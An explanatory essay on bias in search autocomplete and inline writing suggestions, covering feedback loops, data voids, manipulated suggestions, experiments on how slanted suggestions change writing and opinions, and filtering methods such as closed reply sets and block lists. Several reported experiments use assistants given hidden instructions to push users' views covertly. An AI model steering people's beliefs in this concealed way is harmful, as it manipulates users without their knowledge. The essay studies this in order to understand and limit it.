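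None of these experiments used a live suggestion feature, and probably few products yet get 80% of their new data from a model. The closest parallel is systems that recommend films or products. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes simulations in which feedback made popular items more popular and unpopular ones less popular.

A company can break the feedback loop by leaving accepted suggestions out of its training data. An email provider can record which words a user accepted, but a company that gathers web pages usually can't tell which words on them began as suggestions. Google researchers had the same problem with machine translation and began to put a hidden mark in their system's translations so that later models would not learn from them.

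Another remedy is to learn from something other than users' choices of query. *Counterfactual Learning To Rank for Utility-Maximizing Query Autocompletion* (2022) points out that most autocompletion systems learn to imitate users, by predicting what they will type or which suggestion they will pick. It proposes ranking suggestions by what people do afterwards, such as buying a product or playing a film. A suggestion that people click out of shock and then abandon would presumably rank low. Hiemstra proposes taking suggestions from the clickable text of links on web pages. In tests on an old AOL query log, link text predicted queries slightly less well than past searches did when users had typed one word, but better when they had typed two. This approach would remove the feedback loop through the query log, but people can manipulate links too, so misinformation could still get in.

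A smaller feedback loop can form inside a single mailbox, because Smart Compose and Gemini both adapt to a user's past emails. Unless Google excludes accepted suggestions from the text these features learn from, accepting a phrase makes it slightly more likely to be suggested again.

### Exposure without a search

A search box can suggest an offensive query to many more people than wanted it, because it is hard to predict what someone is looking for from a few typed letters. Hiemstra tested how well suggestions predicted 952 AOL queries. Each list of suggestions scored 1 if the query the person eventually submitted was first, 1/2 if it was second, and so on, or 0 if it was missing. After one letter, the average score was 0.026. The lists had ten entries, so any list containing the right query scored at least 0.1, and at most 26% of the lists could have contained it. The average rose to 0.135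 after three letters and 0.271 after a whole word.

Early in a search, most of the suggestions are other people's queries. Search engines show suggestions from the first letter, but Mitra and colleagues found that people most often pick one after typing slightly more than half of their query. By then they may have seen several lists without using them, and none of those views counts as an acceptance.

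Suppose 10,000 people type "why do teens" and 200 want to ask about suicide. The other 9,800 have many different questions, none of which occurs 200 times. "Why do teens commit suicide" then tops the list for all 10,000, although 98% of them wanted something else. The numbers are invented, but Hazen and colleagues use this completion as an example of a sensitive topic that the prefix did not warrant. The query is reasonable, and a worried parent may need the answer.

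People with very different interests can type the same ambiguous prefix. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) reports that typing "black on white" into a search box brought up suggestions about pottery and fabric alongside "murder stats" and "violence skyrocketing". Someone shopping for a vase would therefore have seen these phrases, which are popular with white supremacists.

In *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) describe experiments with crowd workers that varied the typed text (the prefix), the user's supposed intention and the list of suggestions. Participants judged some suggestions problematic whatever the prefix, and others only after particular prefixes. A reviewer who reads suggestions without the prefix would probably miss the second kind.

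Some apps suggest searches before the user has typed anything. In 2025 the campaign group Global Witness posed as 13-year-olds on TikTok, using seven new accounts on phones with no search history, KTVZ reported. The researchers switched on the app's restricted mode and did not search for anything, yet TikTok suggested sexualised search terms, some of which led to pornography, according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*. Without a search history, the app must have relied mainly on other users' behaviour or on general defaults. TikTok said it had removed content and improved its search suggestions after hearing of the findings. It had also said it took immediate action after an earlier warning that spring, but the group repeated the exercise and found the same problem.

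### News spikes

Search engines give weight to recent queries so that they can suggest today's news, which makes them sensitive to brief bursts of anger. Hazen and colleagues used Google Trends to compare a neutral, factual query with a derogatory one over 18 months for each of two polarising Americans, the Democratic politician Maxine Waters and the conservative commentator Tucker Carlson. The derogatory queries typically surged when a news event showed the person in a bad light, and often overtook the neutral ones.

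An insulting suggestion can keep appearing after the anger behind it has faded. In a hypothetical system that ranks queries by their total searches over the past 14 days, a neutral query about a politician gets 100 searches a day and an insulting one gets 20. After a scandal, the insulting query gets 2,000 searches a day for two days, then drops back to 20. Its 14-day total stays above the neutral query's 1,400 for another 13 days, during which the search engine suggests it to people who may not have heard of the scandal. With a one-year window, the neutral query would rank higher, with 36,500 searches to about 11,300, but the system would be slow to suggest anything new.

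Attacks and political disputes can have the same effect on searches about whole groups. According to The Express Tribune's *The rise of hate search*, hateful queries made up about 20% of top searches about Muslims before the December 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, and more than half in the hours after it. Searches for information about Islam also rose, but much less. Jewish News' *Brits make 170,000 antisemitic Google searches a year* reported that antisemitic searches in Britain rose by almost 80% in April 2018, after the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn met Jewish communal leaders. *Hidden Hate* found that antisemitic searches could rise even after positive media attention to Jews or Israel.

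These figures count searches, and companies may suppress many of the resulting suggestions. Moderators can use a sudden rise in searches as a warning to check the suggestions for a person's name. They often can't tell whether the rise comes from a coordinated campaign or from many people who are angry at the same time.

### Rare prefixes and data voids

Displacing a popular query takes a large spike in searches, but a handful may be enough to change the suggestions for a rare prefix. Golebiewski and boyd use the term "data void" for a search topic on which the available material is scarce, missing or deeply problematic, and they apply it to both suggestions and search results. Very few people begin a query with "Jews are", and many of those who do are hostile to Jews. A list ranked by frequency therefore reflects the opinions of those few people, even if nearly everyone else would reject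 them. Prolific writers cause a milder form of the same problem, because their text has more influence than their numbers would suggest.

Many searches have little or no history behind them. In 2016 a Google spokesperson said that 15% of each day's searches were new, according to The Forward's *Google Yanks ‘Are Jews Evil?’ Search Suggestion*. That figure doesn't measure how often people meet a data void, because a new query may still begin with a common prefix.

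Golebiewski and boyd, one of whom worked on Bing, think that most offensive suggestions in data voids come from prejudiced people making genuine searches rather than from organised groups. Sparse data can also produce harmless mistakes. In Bing's logs, Hazen and colleagues found a query for a health insurer "of ill", in which "ill" was a misspelling of the abbreviation for Illinois.

People sometimes interfere with suggestions deliberately, which is easiest when a data void suddenly attracts attention. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Some people then promoted a false claim that the attacker belonged to antifa, a loose movement of militant anti-fascists. They got "Antifa" into the search suggestions, and within hours Newsweek had a headline about the claim. Later headlines that denied the claim still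 put the two names together.

The best estimate of how common manipulation is concerns advertising, not hate or politics. In *Game of Missuggestions* (2018), Wang, Mi and colleagues studied 114 million suggestions for about 14 million prefixes, collected mostly in early 2017. They judged that 0.48% of Google's suggestions showed signs of commercial manipulation, compared with 0.37% of Bing's and 0.2% of Yahoo's. The often-quoted figure of about 0.5% is Google's. Because each prefix has several suggestions, a higher share of prefixes, about 1.8%, had at least one manipulated suggestion.

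Wang and colleagues did not sample search terms at random. They started from a million popular terms, many of them commercial, and added several hundred about gambling and medicines, where they expected more manipulation. Rates ranged by subject from about 0.5% for travel to about 4% for loans. The overall figure probably overstates the problem for everyday searches, and it is weak evidence about rare prefixes, where manipulation should be easiest.

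## What biased suggestions do to the people who see them

A biased suggestion can change what people write, what they search for and what they believe. Each effect needs its own evidence, because people can accept a phrase they don't agree with, or reject one and still be influenced by it. Experiments show the effect on writing most clearly. Three large experiments also found an effect on belief, but measured it soon after people finished writing. The evidence on searching is weaker.

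### Effects on writing

In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos asked 38 people to review four restaurants each on their own phones. The keyboard offered three phrases at a time. It favoured positive phrases for two of the reviews and negative phrases for the other two, so the researchers could compare each person's writing under both conditions. The slant was fairly mild, because the program started with the three most likely phrases and swapped in a more positive or negative one only if it was at least 36% as likely as the phrase it replaced.

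Other people then rated the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive keyboard and 0.98 with the negative one. That gap is about three quarters as large as the one associated with an extra star in the reviewer's own rating of the restaurant. The amount of negative content did not differ reliably, perhaps because even the "negative" keyboard offered slightly more positive phrases than negative ones.

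Participants rated the restaurants before and after writing. Their ratings rose by 0.27 stars with the positive keyboard and 0.10 with the negative one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows a change in what people wrote but not in their opinions, although with 38 people it could have missed a small change. Participants also made more favourable comments about the positive keyboard, so a company that relied on user satisfaction might never notice the bias.

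Everyone in the experiment wrote with suggestions, so the results can't show how much either keyboard changed what people would have written without them. The researchers called the phrases "shortcuts" so that participants wouldn't treat them as instructions. But they also asked about the phrases' tone after every review, and at least one participant realised that the researchers were interested in tone.

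A slant like this can arise without anyone intending it. Arnold and colleagues had earlier trained a model on equal numbers of one-star to five-star reviews and compared its phrases with what reviewers had written. For phrases at the start of a sentence, crowd workers judged the model's more positive than the reviewer's in 164 of 263 cases. Single-word suggestions showed no clear slant. Longer suggestions seem more prone to bias, which matters now that Gmail drafts whole replies.

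Suggestions can also make writing more uniform. In a later experiment on image captions, *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) found that people given suggestions wrote shorter captions and used fewer words that the system had not predicted.

The most predictable text may seem foreign to users far from the culture that dominates the training data. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own countries all their lives. Everyone wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 participants to receive inline suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the rest wrote unaided.

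GPT-4o's most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for food and Christmas for festivals, although nobody had instructed it to favour Western culture. It did adapt when the text already had an Indian context. Indians who used it wrote more like Americans. They shifted towards Western choices, including in food, and tended to describe their own food and festivals as an outsider might.

The Indians also relied on the assistant more, with accepted suggestions supplying 53% of the characters in their texts, compared with 42% in the Americans'. With suggestions, the Indians finished 35% faster and the Americans 30% faster, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted.

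Agarwal and colleagues argue that the Indians also had to correct the suggestions more often, since they changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for the Americans. This claim is shaky because the statistical test treated 100 resamplings of the same tasks as independent measurements, which makes almost any gap look significant. With 144 Indian tasks and 116 American ones, a four-point gap could easily be chance.

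The main finding about style doesn't depend on that test, but it comes from a small sample in which only 24 Indians wrote unaided. The tasks also asked directly about culture, where a Western slant would show most easily. Participants received a flat $2, which gave them a reason to accept suggestions that saved time. On the other hand, Indians who take jobs on an international website probably know American culture better than most Indians do, so the cultural clash could be sharper for other users.

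### Effects on searching

People who accept a search suggestion also read its results, so the suggestion affects more than the wording of their search. Antisemitic questions fell by about 10% after Google removed "are Jews evil", which is a rough real-world measure of this effect for one suggestion. Most of the experiments come from Robert Epstein, an American psychologist who argues that search engines can sway elections.

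*Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?* (Epstein, 2017) describes several experiments, each with about 300 Americans, the first of them shortly before the 2016 presidential election. The main result was a negativity bias. *The Search Suggestion Effect* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018) reports that suggestions containing negative words draw "far more clicks" than neutral ones. If so, a search engine could help a candidate by hiding negative suggestions about that person while showing them for an opponent.

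A 2024 version of this research covered five randomised experiments, the last of which simulated an election. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the participants were undecided and mostly unfamiliar with the candidates. The researchers concluded that a single negative suggestion can affect opinions "dramatically" because it leads people to search results that may be strongly biased against the candidate.

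If that explanation is right and the biased results change people's opinions, the experiment can't separate the effect of a suggestion from the effect of the results it leads to. To isolate the suggestion's effect, researchers would have to show everyone the same results, whichever suggestion they clicked. People with no opinion about unfamiliar candidates are also among the easiest to persuade. A voter who has already typed half a question may pay less attention to a negative suggestion than a participant in a simulated election does.

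Critics have also criticized an earlier study in which Epstein compared Google's suggestions about Hillary Clinton with those of Bing and Yahoo. *Dr. Epstein, You Don't Understand How Search Engines Work*, an article from the marketing agency iPullRank, points out that Bing and Yahoo have older users, who may search for different things. Bing also powers Yahoo, so the two were not independent comparisons. Both points weaken the inference that Google had interfered with its suggestions, but they don't affect the experiments on what people click.

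In *Responsible epistemic technologies*, the philosophers Miller and Record (2017) make a more general argument that doesn't depend on anyone manipulating an election. People form many of their beliefs by asking questions, and what they learn depends on what they ask. A search box suggests questions just as a user is deciding what to ask, so it can change the evidence they find, even if they then judge that evidence sensibly. Miller and Record write of "changes in users' epistemic actions, particularly their inquiry and belief formation", in a passage that Hazen and colleagues quote.

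Suppose someone wants to know the symptoms of bipolar disorder and sees the suggestion "bipolar disorder is [fake]", one of Hazen and colleagues' examples. They click it out of curiosity and spend ten minutes reading about whether the illness exists. They may correctly conclude that it does, but they have not learned the symptoms, and they now think of the illness as something people argue about.

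Miller and Record assign responsibility according to what each party can practicably do. A user can't find out why a suggestion appeared or what the system left out, but the search company can change the list, so they place most of the responsibility on the company. They want it to remove suggestions that result from organised attacks, perpetuate damaging stereotypes or link named individuals with negative traits.

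One objection is that influencing what people ask can't be wrong in itself, because any ranking of suggestions favours some questions over others. The influence is often helpful, as when a patient finds the name of a medicine they didn't know. Miller and Record's narrower list mostly avoids this objection because its criterion is the damage a suggestion does. The argument explains how harm could occur, but a company can't use it to estimate how many people actually change their question.

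### Effects on belief

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether suggestions can change people's opinions as well as what they write. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to some participants that social media is good for society and to others that it is bad. Independent judges found that 86% of the complete sentences it suggested took the intended side.

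Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences. Jakesch and colleagues report that the favourable assistant made such sentences about twice as likely. Because that figure comes from a logistic regression, it probably means the odds doubled, which would raise the share to about 44%. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, so they had not simply copied their posts.

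In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. This was a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted answers by 0.19 the other way. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

Many participants did not notice the slant. Even among those whose views the assistant's suggestions contradicted, only 30% said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those whose views they supported.

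Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant and a topic on which few people have firm views, so most real suggestions should have less effect. They didn't ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have made people stick to it. Instead, they asked participants afterwards to recall their earlier views, but the assistant had apparently influenced those memories too. Some participants may have tried to please the researchers, but only about 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

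*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to more divisive subjects, including standardised tests in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. The researchers ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reported that the shift was almost half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and it appeared even among people who used none of the suggestions. About three quarters of participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

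Arguments that people hadn't considered can't fully explain why the suggestions changed their opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed some participants similar suggestions as static text, and these participants' opinions moved less than those of people who used the live assistant.

Jakesch and colleagues discuss another explanation, that people infer their opinions partly from their own behaviour. Someone who has just written that social media brings people together may conclude that they believe it. This fits the weaker effect of static text, but fits less well with the shift among people who accepted no suggestions. Perhaps the suggestions influenced what those people typed themselves, or interrupted their thinking.

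Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the effect. This suggests that companies can't deal with bias just by putting a notice under the text box.

Warnings have worked better for chatbots. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning gave people some protection when they read it before talking with a chatbot that tried to change their views. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 60 British policy issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. A label did little, but a card that disclosed the chatbot's aim and exact instructions reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated 2 percentage points or more.

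The experiments used different topics and warnings, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. But there is a plausible reason for it. In a conversation, people can see which sentences are the chatbot's and discount them. An inline suggestion continues the user's own sentence, often in the first person, and once the user presses Tab to accept it, nothing marks it as someone else's.

These experiments on belief all concern policies or technology, but search boxes also suggest general statements about groups of people. For example, *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that Google's autocomplete in Spanish followed "men need" with "to have sexual relations".

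The experiments in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, published in 2025, come closer to this kind of bias. Participants chose traits for male and female characters, first alone and then with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that challenged stereotypes reversed the pattern. In the third experiment, with about 190 people, the effect was very large, accounting for 60% of the variation left after setting aside the other factors (a partial eta squared of 0.60). However, participants could see the recommendations as they chose, so the result measures how readily people follow advice and provides little evidence about what they believed afterward.

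### Effects outside experiments

Participants in an experiment have to write about the chosen topic, but people using a chatbot or an email program in daily life may hardly ever mention it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

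Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation.

The shift in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, at about 0.2 standard deviations, was roughly six times that of the covert chatbot. This doesn't mean that inline suggestions are six times as dangerous. Everyone in that experiment had to write about social media, the subject on which the assistants were slanted, and answered the survey in the same session. Across all the users of a real product, the average effect would be closer to:

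average shift = share of users who write about the topic × average shift among those users

If 5% of an email service's users wrote about some policy, and a slanted assistant moved each of them by 0.2 standard deviations, the average shift across all users would be 0.01 standard deviations. The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the effect lasts, which none of the experiments on inline suggestions described here tested.

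The covert chatbot is also an imperfect stand-in for inline suggestions. It could make a whole argument, with facts and examples, while an inline suggestion is usually a phrase or a sentence. Most inline suggestions also go unused. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted 12.3% of those they saw and dismissed most of the others within half a second. But the chatbot's arguments stayed in its own answers, while an accepted suggestion becomes part of what the user tells other people. The chatbot's task was also harder because it had to oppose each person's existing view, while a keyboard with biased suggestions would push everyone the same way, including people who already leaned that way.

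The field experiment doesn't rule out that inline suggestions influence people more per encounter than a covert chatbot does. But it does give good reason to expect much smaller effects in ordinary use than in the writing experiments, because a keyboard can't make anyone write about the death penalty either. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the wider point that AI systems now beat expert human persuaders in studies, but evidence of such persuasion in the real world is missing.

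Mor Naaman, who worked on both experiments with slanted assistants, accepts that suggestions in a banal email may not matter much. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports the concern that a great many people could use the same biased model to write about public questions. Even a shift of one percentage point could decide a close vote, but only if the product had a consistent slant on the issue and many undecided people wrote about it before voting.

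Suggestions can make reviews more positive or essays more American even when they have little or no effect on the writers' opinions. Other people will read those reviews and essays, and some of that text may become training data for later models.

### Harms that need no change of belief

Many of the harms that Hazen and colleagues list don't depend on persuasion. The suggestion "women are [evil]" insults a woman who sees it even if she doesn't believe it, and she learns that other people may have searched for it. "Self-harm is [selfish]" can distress someone who has self-harmed.

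Suggestions can also harm people who never see them. If a search for a job applicant's name brings up "[is a criminal]", an employer who doubts the claim may still choose someone else to be safe. An awkward suggested reply can embarrass the person who sends it by mistake. Some suggestions do harm because they are accurate. Hazen and colleagues give the example of a system that completes a search for a person's home address with the address itself. If that person is hiding from a violent former partner, the partner could find them after seeing the suggestion once.

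## Limiting what can be suggested: closed reply sets, banned words and suppressed prefixes

The strictest way to prevent these harms is to let a system choose only from text that people have approved in advance. Google took this approach with Smart Reply, its first suggested-reply feature. Looser controls let the system produce almost anything and then remove particular words, queries or patterns. They allow more varied suggestions, but they work only against problems that someone has foreseen.

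### Closed reply sets

Kannan and colleagues needed a closed reply set (a fixed set of approved replies) because their model learned from real email, where some very common replies were unsuitable. Their examples include the misspelled "your the best!", "thanks hon!", which is too familiar for most correspondents, and "Leave me alone". Removing bad words from the model's vocabulary might have dealt with swearing and misspellings, but they judged that it would not be enough for politically incorrect statements, because people can phrase these in so many ways. It would also miss "Leave me alone", because each word is harmless on its own.

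To build the set, a program first collected the anonymised sentences that occurred most often across many users' emails, a few million in all. The program then reduced each one to its grammatical core, so that "Thanks for your kind update" and "Thanks for the status update" counted as versions of the same message.

The team then grouped the sentences by meaning. They chose about 100 clusters, such as "thanks" and "sounds good", and supplied three to five example replies for each. The program linked every sentence to the short runs of words it contained, and cluster labels spread between sentences that shared one. The label "thanks" could spread from "Thank you" to "Thank you for updating". After five rounds, the program picked 100 random sentences that still had no label, treated them as possible new clusters, and started again. It stopped when no new clusters appeared.

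Human raters then checked the sentences that best fitted each cluster. A rater saw a reply, its cluster's name and a few examples, and decided whether the reply belonged there. Because raters were judging meaning, "Leave me alone" could pass as a member of a cluster of rebuffs. Much of the protection against offence must therefore have come from elsewhere, such as the choice of clusters and Google's general ban on expletives and slurs.

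When an email arrived, the model searched for a reply one word at a time, using the same beam search that Smart Compose later used. Here, though, Google had stored the approved replies as a tree of words, and the search kept only beginnings that appeared in the tree, so it could not produce an unapproved reply, however probable. If the tree held "I can't make it" and "I can't wait" but no other reply starting with "I can't", the only possible next words were "make" and "wait", even if the model gave "stand" a higher probability. The search was also fast, and when it kept 16 beginnings at each step, it found the same best reply as a full comparison of all approved replies 93% of the time.

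A separate model, called the trigger, controlled whether users saw any suggested replies. It was meant to exclude newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics, and it allowed suggestions for about 11% of messages. Google trained it on whether people had answered similar messages from their phones. Such answers are good evidence that a quick reply would be useful but poor evidence that the topic is safe, since people also answer emails about a death in the family.

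The forced refusal corrected a different kind of bias, the model's tendency to give refusals low scores. Kannan and colleagues thought this reflected how people write email, because they agree more often than they refuse and tend to refuse indirectly. When the best replies all meant "yes", the system ran a second search among only the approved refusals and added a "no" to give users "a real choice". It did the opposite when an email produced only refusals. Most controls on suggestions only remove things, but this one adds something that the data made unlikely.

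Google soon replaced the model with one that needed much less computation, described in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017). The new model kept both the fixed set of replies and the forced refusal.

The main drawback of a closed set is that it leaves out most of what people write. In a sample of 10 million short replies, more than 40% occurred only once, and a set built from frequent sentences can't include any of those. Smart Reply still produced about 12,900 different suggestions a day, with 376 meanings. An approved reply can also be wrong for the occasion. One of the original clusters was "i love you", which suits a spouse much better than a manager.

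Gmail has since moved to replies that Gemini generates, but closed sets remain useful where only a few suggestions make sense. Google Cloud's *Configure autocomplete* explains that companies can import their own list of search suggestions into Gemini Enterprise, Google's search and assistant product for businesses. It gives the example of a small online bookstore whose search box suggests only the titles it sells. Google expects generated suggestions to work better for most companies and recommends a fixed list only in rare cases.

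### Removing words during generation

Smart Compose has to continue whatever sentence the user has begun, so it could not use a closed set. Google instead drops unwanted words during beam search, including some that Chen and colleagues describe as "undesirable for product reasons".

Suppose a user types "My boss is an" and the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.30, "expert" 0.12 and "engineer" 0.10. If "idiot" is on the banned list, the program deletes it before building any sentence from it, and "expert" becomes the leading candidate. Deleting the word early lets the program build sentences from the other candidates. If it filtered only finished sentences, all of them might begin with "idiot", leaving nothing to show. Even with early deletion, the user may see no suggestion, because 0.12 could be below the confidence threshold.

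This method checks one word at a time, so it can't stop an offensive sentence made of ordinary words, such as "women belong in the kitchen". It also can't distinguish a fair guess at a pronoun from a stereotype, so Google responded to the investor problem by banning every suggestion with a gendered pronoun.

Paul Lambert, Gmail's product manager, told Reuters that Gmail's ban on gendered pronouns affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have suggested something, according to Global News. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen Gmail's engineering, said, "The only reliable technique we have is to be conservative." Google applied the same ban to Smart Reply, and LinkedIn told Reuters that it also avoided gendered pronouns in its predicted messages.

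The loss averages under 1%, but all of it falls on sentences that need a pronoun, including those in which the right one is obvious. Someone who types "My sister called, so I told" won't be offered "her". A more precise rule would allow a pronoun when it is clear from the text whom it refers to, but programs of that time could not reliably work this out. Agolo, a New York company that summarised business documents, told Reuters that its software could not always match pronouns to names, so it quoted several sentences for context.

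A common objection is that the ban hides the bias without removing it. The model still links investors with men, and such associations can appear in words that nobody has banned, as when phone keyboards completed "police" as "policeman". Bias can appear in even more ways in other languages. In Spanish, for which Google was preparing Smart Compose, adjectives also have gender. The question "are you tired?" is "¿estás cansado?" to a man and "¿estás cansada?" to a woman, and neither version contains a gendered pronoun.

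The objection is correct about the model, and Chen and colleagues presented the ban only as a way to limit the effect while they looked for better methods. But users don't see the model's probabilities, and the ban reliably stopped Smart Compose from suggesting the wrong pronoun for someone's investor. The hidden bias matters more if a company uses the same model in another product and forgets to apply the ban there, or if the stereotype appears in an adjective or a job title.

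### Block lists and templates

Search engines mostly rank complete queries, so they can check each candidate as a whole. Hazen and colleagues describe two kinds of block list. The first contains words and suppresses any suggestion that includes one of them, while the second contains whole queries and suppresses only exact matches.

Query lists are precise and quick to use. When someone reports an offensive suggestion, a moderator can add it to the list immediately, and it will stay blocked even if a later update to the other filters would have let it through. But query lists don't generalise to other wordings. If a moderator blocks "orla quint is a liar" (Orla Quint is an invented politician), the system can still suggest "is orla quint a liar".

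Templates cover such variations. The program identifies people's names in a query and looks for patterns such as "[person] is [insult]", "is [person] [insult]" and "why is [person] so [insult]". With these three patterns and a list of 200 insults, it can block 600 queries about each person whose name it recognises. Developers can combine many patterns into a compact set of rules, called a grammar. A grammar works fairly well for common queries, which are usually short, but it misses longer or more unusual ones until someone adds a rule for them.

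Templates can also make moderation fairer. If most of a search engine's users support one party, they will probably report more insults about that party's politicians. Blocking only the reported queries would then protect those politicians better than their opponents. Hazen and colleagues recommend updating the filter to suppress the same insult no matter whom it targets.

Companies that buy search software get similar tools. Google Cloud customers can block up to 1,000 terms, and for each term they can block either suggestions that match it exactly or any suggestion that contains it. A new list takes a day or two to take effect, which is slow if an offensive suggestion is already spreading on social media. ServiceNow, which makes workplace software, describes in *Prevent the creation of suggestions in special cases* an exclusion list that accepts patterns as well as words. An administrator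 can use it to exclude expletives, or every search that contains several numbers, in case one is a phone number.

When Google Cloud takes suggestions from past searches, it also normally requires that a query has been entered eight times, by at least three people, within a period of some months. The rule is mainly meant to protect privacy, so that an account number one customer keeps typing into the search box is not suggested to others. It offers little protection against abuse, since three people could meet the requirement in a few minutes. Administrators can raise both numbers, but they then lose harmless suggestions that only a few people have searched for.

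People can evade all these methods by disguising the wording of an insult so that it matches nothing on the list.

### Silencing a whole prefix

When a filter removes one suggestion, the next candidate takes its place and may be just as bad. Search engines can deal with this with what Hazen and colleagues call an N-strike rule. If the filters find N or more problematic queries near the top of the original list for a prefix, the system shows no suggestions for that prefix.

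Suppose a user types "orla quint is" and the search engine finds six candidates.

| Rank | Candidate | What the lists and templates do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | orla quint is a moron | The word list blocks "moron" |
| 2 | orla quint is a liar | The query list blocks it because a user reported it |
| 3 | orla quint is a joke | A template blocks it |
| 4 | orla quint is married | Nothing |
| 5 | orla quint is only in it for the money | Nothing |
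| 6 | orla quint is running for mayor | Nothing |

Putting "liar" or "joke" on the company's word list would also block searches for the film *Liar Liar* and for knock-knock jokes. The template therefore treats "a joke" as an insult only after a person's name. No rule covers the fifth candidate, which makes an unproven accusation in ordinary words.

After the lists and the template are applied, the fourth, fifth and sixth candidates remain, and the accusation is now second on the list. If N is 3, the three blocked queries are enough to suppress all suggestions, so the user loses two useful ones along with the accusation. If N is 4, all three remaining suggestions appear, including the accusation.

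The rule works because a filter that catches several insults for a prefix has probably missed others. Suppose a filter has a 0.8 probability of catching each problematic query. If a prefix has eight such queries, the chance that at least one gets past the filter is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. With N set at 3, the rule would suppress all suggestions for that prefix about 99.9% of the time. A prefix with only one problematic query would keep its other suggestions, unless the filter wrongly flagged some of those too. This calculation assumes that the filter's misses are independent, but people who use one unlisted insult probably use others, so the rule would work less well in practice.

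Hazen and colleagues reported in 2020 that Google and Bing offered no suggestions for "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are", all of which had produced highly inappropriate completions in the past. Showing no suggestions is probably right for these prefixes, because suggestions could help few of the people who type them. The choice is harder for a politician's name, because many people who type one have ordinary questions.

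An even broader option is to switch the whole feature off. GOV.UK, the British government's website, uses Google's autocompletion software. Its developer manual, *Search autocomplete* (2025), says staff can turn off every suggestion on the site if a bad one appears and the block list can't fix it. A later page, *Prevent an unhelpful autocomplete suggestion* (2026), describes how they handle smaller problems by adding the suggestion to the block list.

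### Harmless suggestions that get blocked

False suppression means withholding a harmless suggestion, and each kind of rule causes it differently. A filter that searches for strings of letters also blocks harmless words that contain them. The best-known case, which gave the Scunthorpe problem its name, occurred in 1996, when AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. In 2018 Google hurriedly changed its shopping search to hide weapons, and the change also blocked searches for Burgundy wine because "Burgundy" contains "gun".

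Matching only whole words keeps a filter from blocking Scunthorpe and Burgundy. It doesn't help with glue guns or the band Guns N' Roses, which the same change to Google's shopping search also blocked. It also fails for "what is pond [scum]", because "scum" is a complete word. A filter has to consider the rest of that query to let it through.

Templates take the rest of the query into account but can still misclassify it. "Judd apatow [sick in the head]" looks like an insult to a film director but is the title of his book. "Stupid girl [jennifer nettles]" refers to a song. "Prince william [trash]" is probably from someone looking for refuse collection in Prince William County, Virginia. Hazen and colleagues suggest checking queries against a database of titles, businesses and other known names before suppressing them. This should prevent the suppression of famous books and songs, though a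 new song or a small local business may not be in the database yet.

Some lists block subjects as well as insults. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found a list of 1,170 banned words in GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes computer code. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". GitHub had stored the words as hashes, codes calculated from the words that can't easily be turned back into them. This kept offensive words out of plain sight but also made the list harder for users to inspect. Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there more to prevent embarrassment than to protect anyone.

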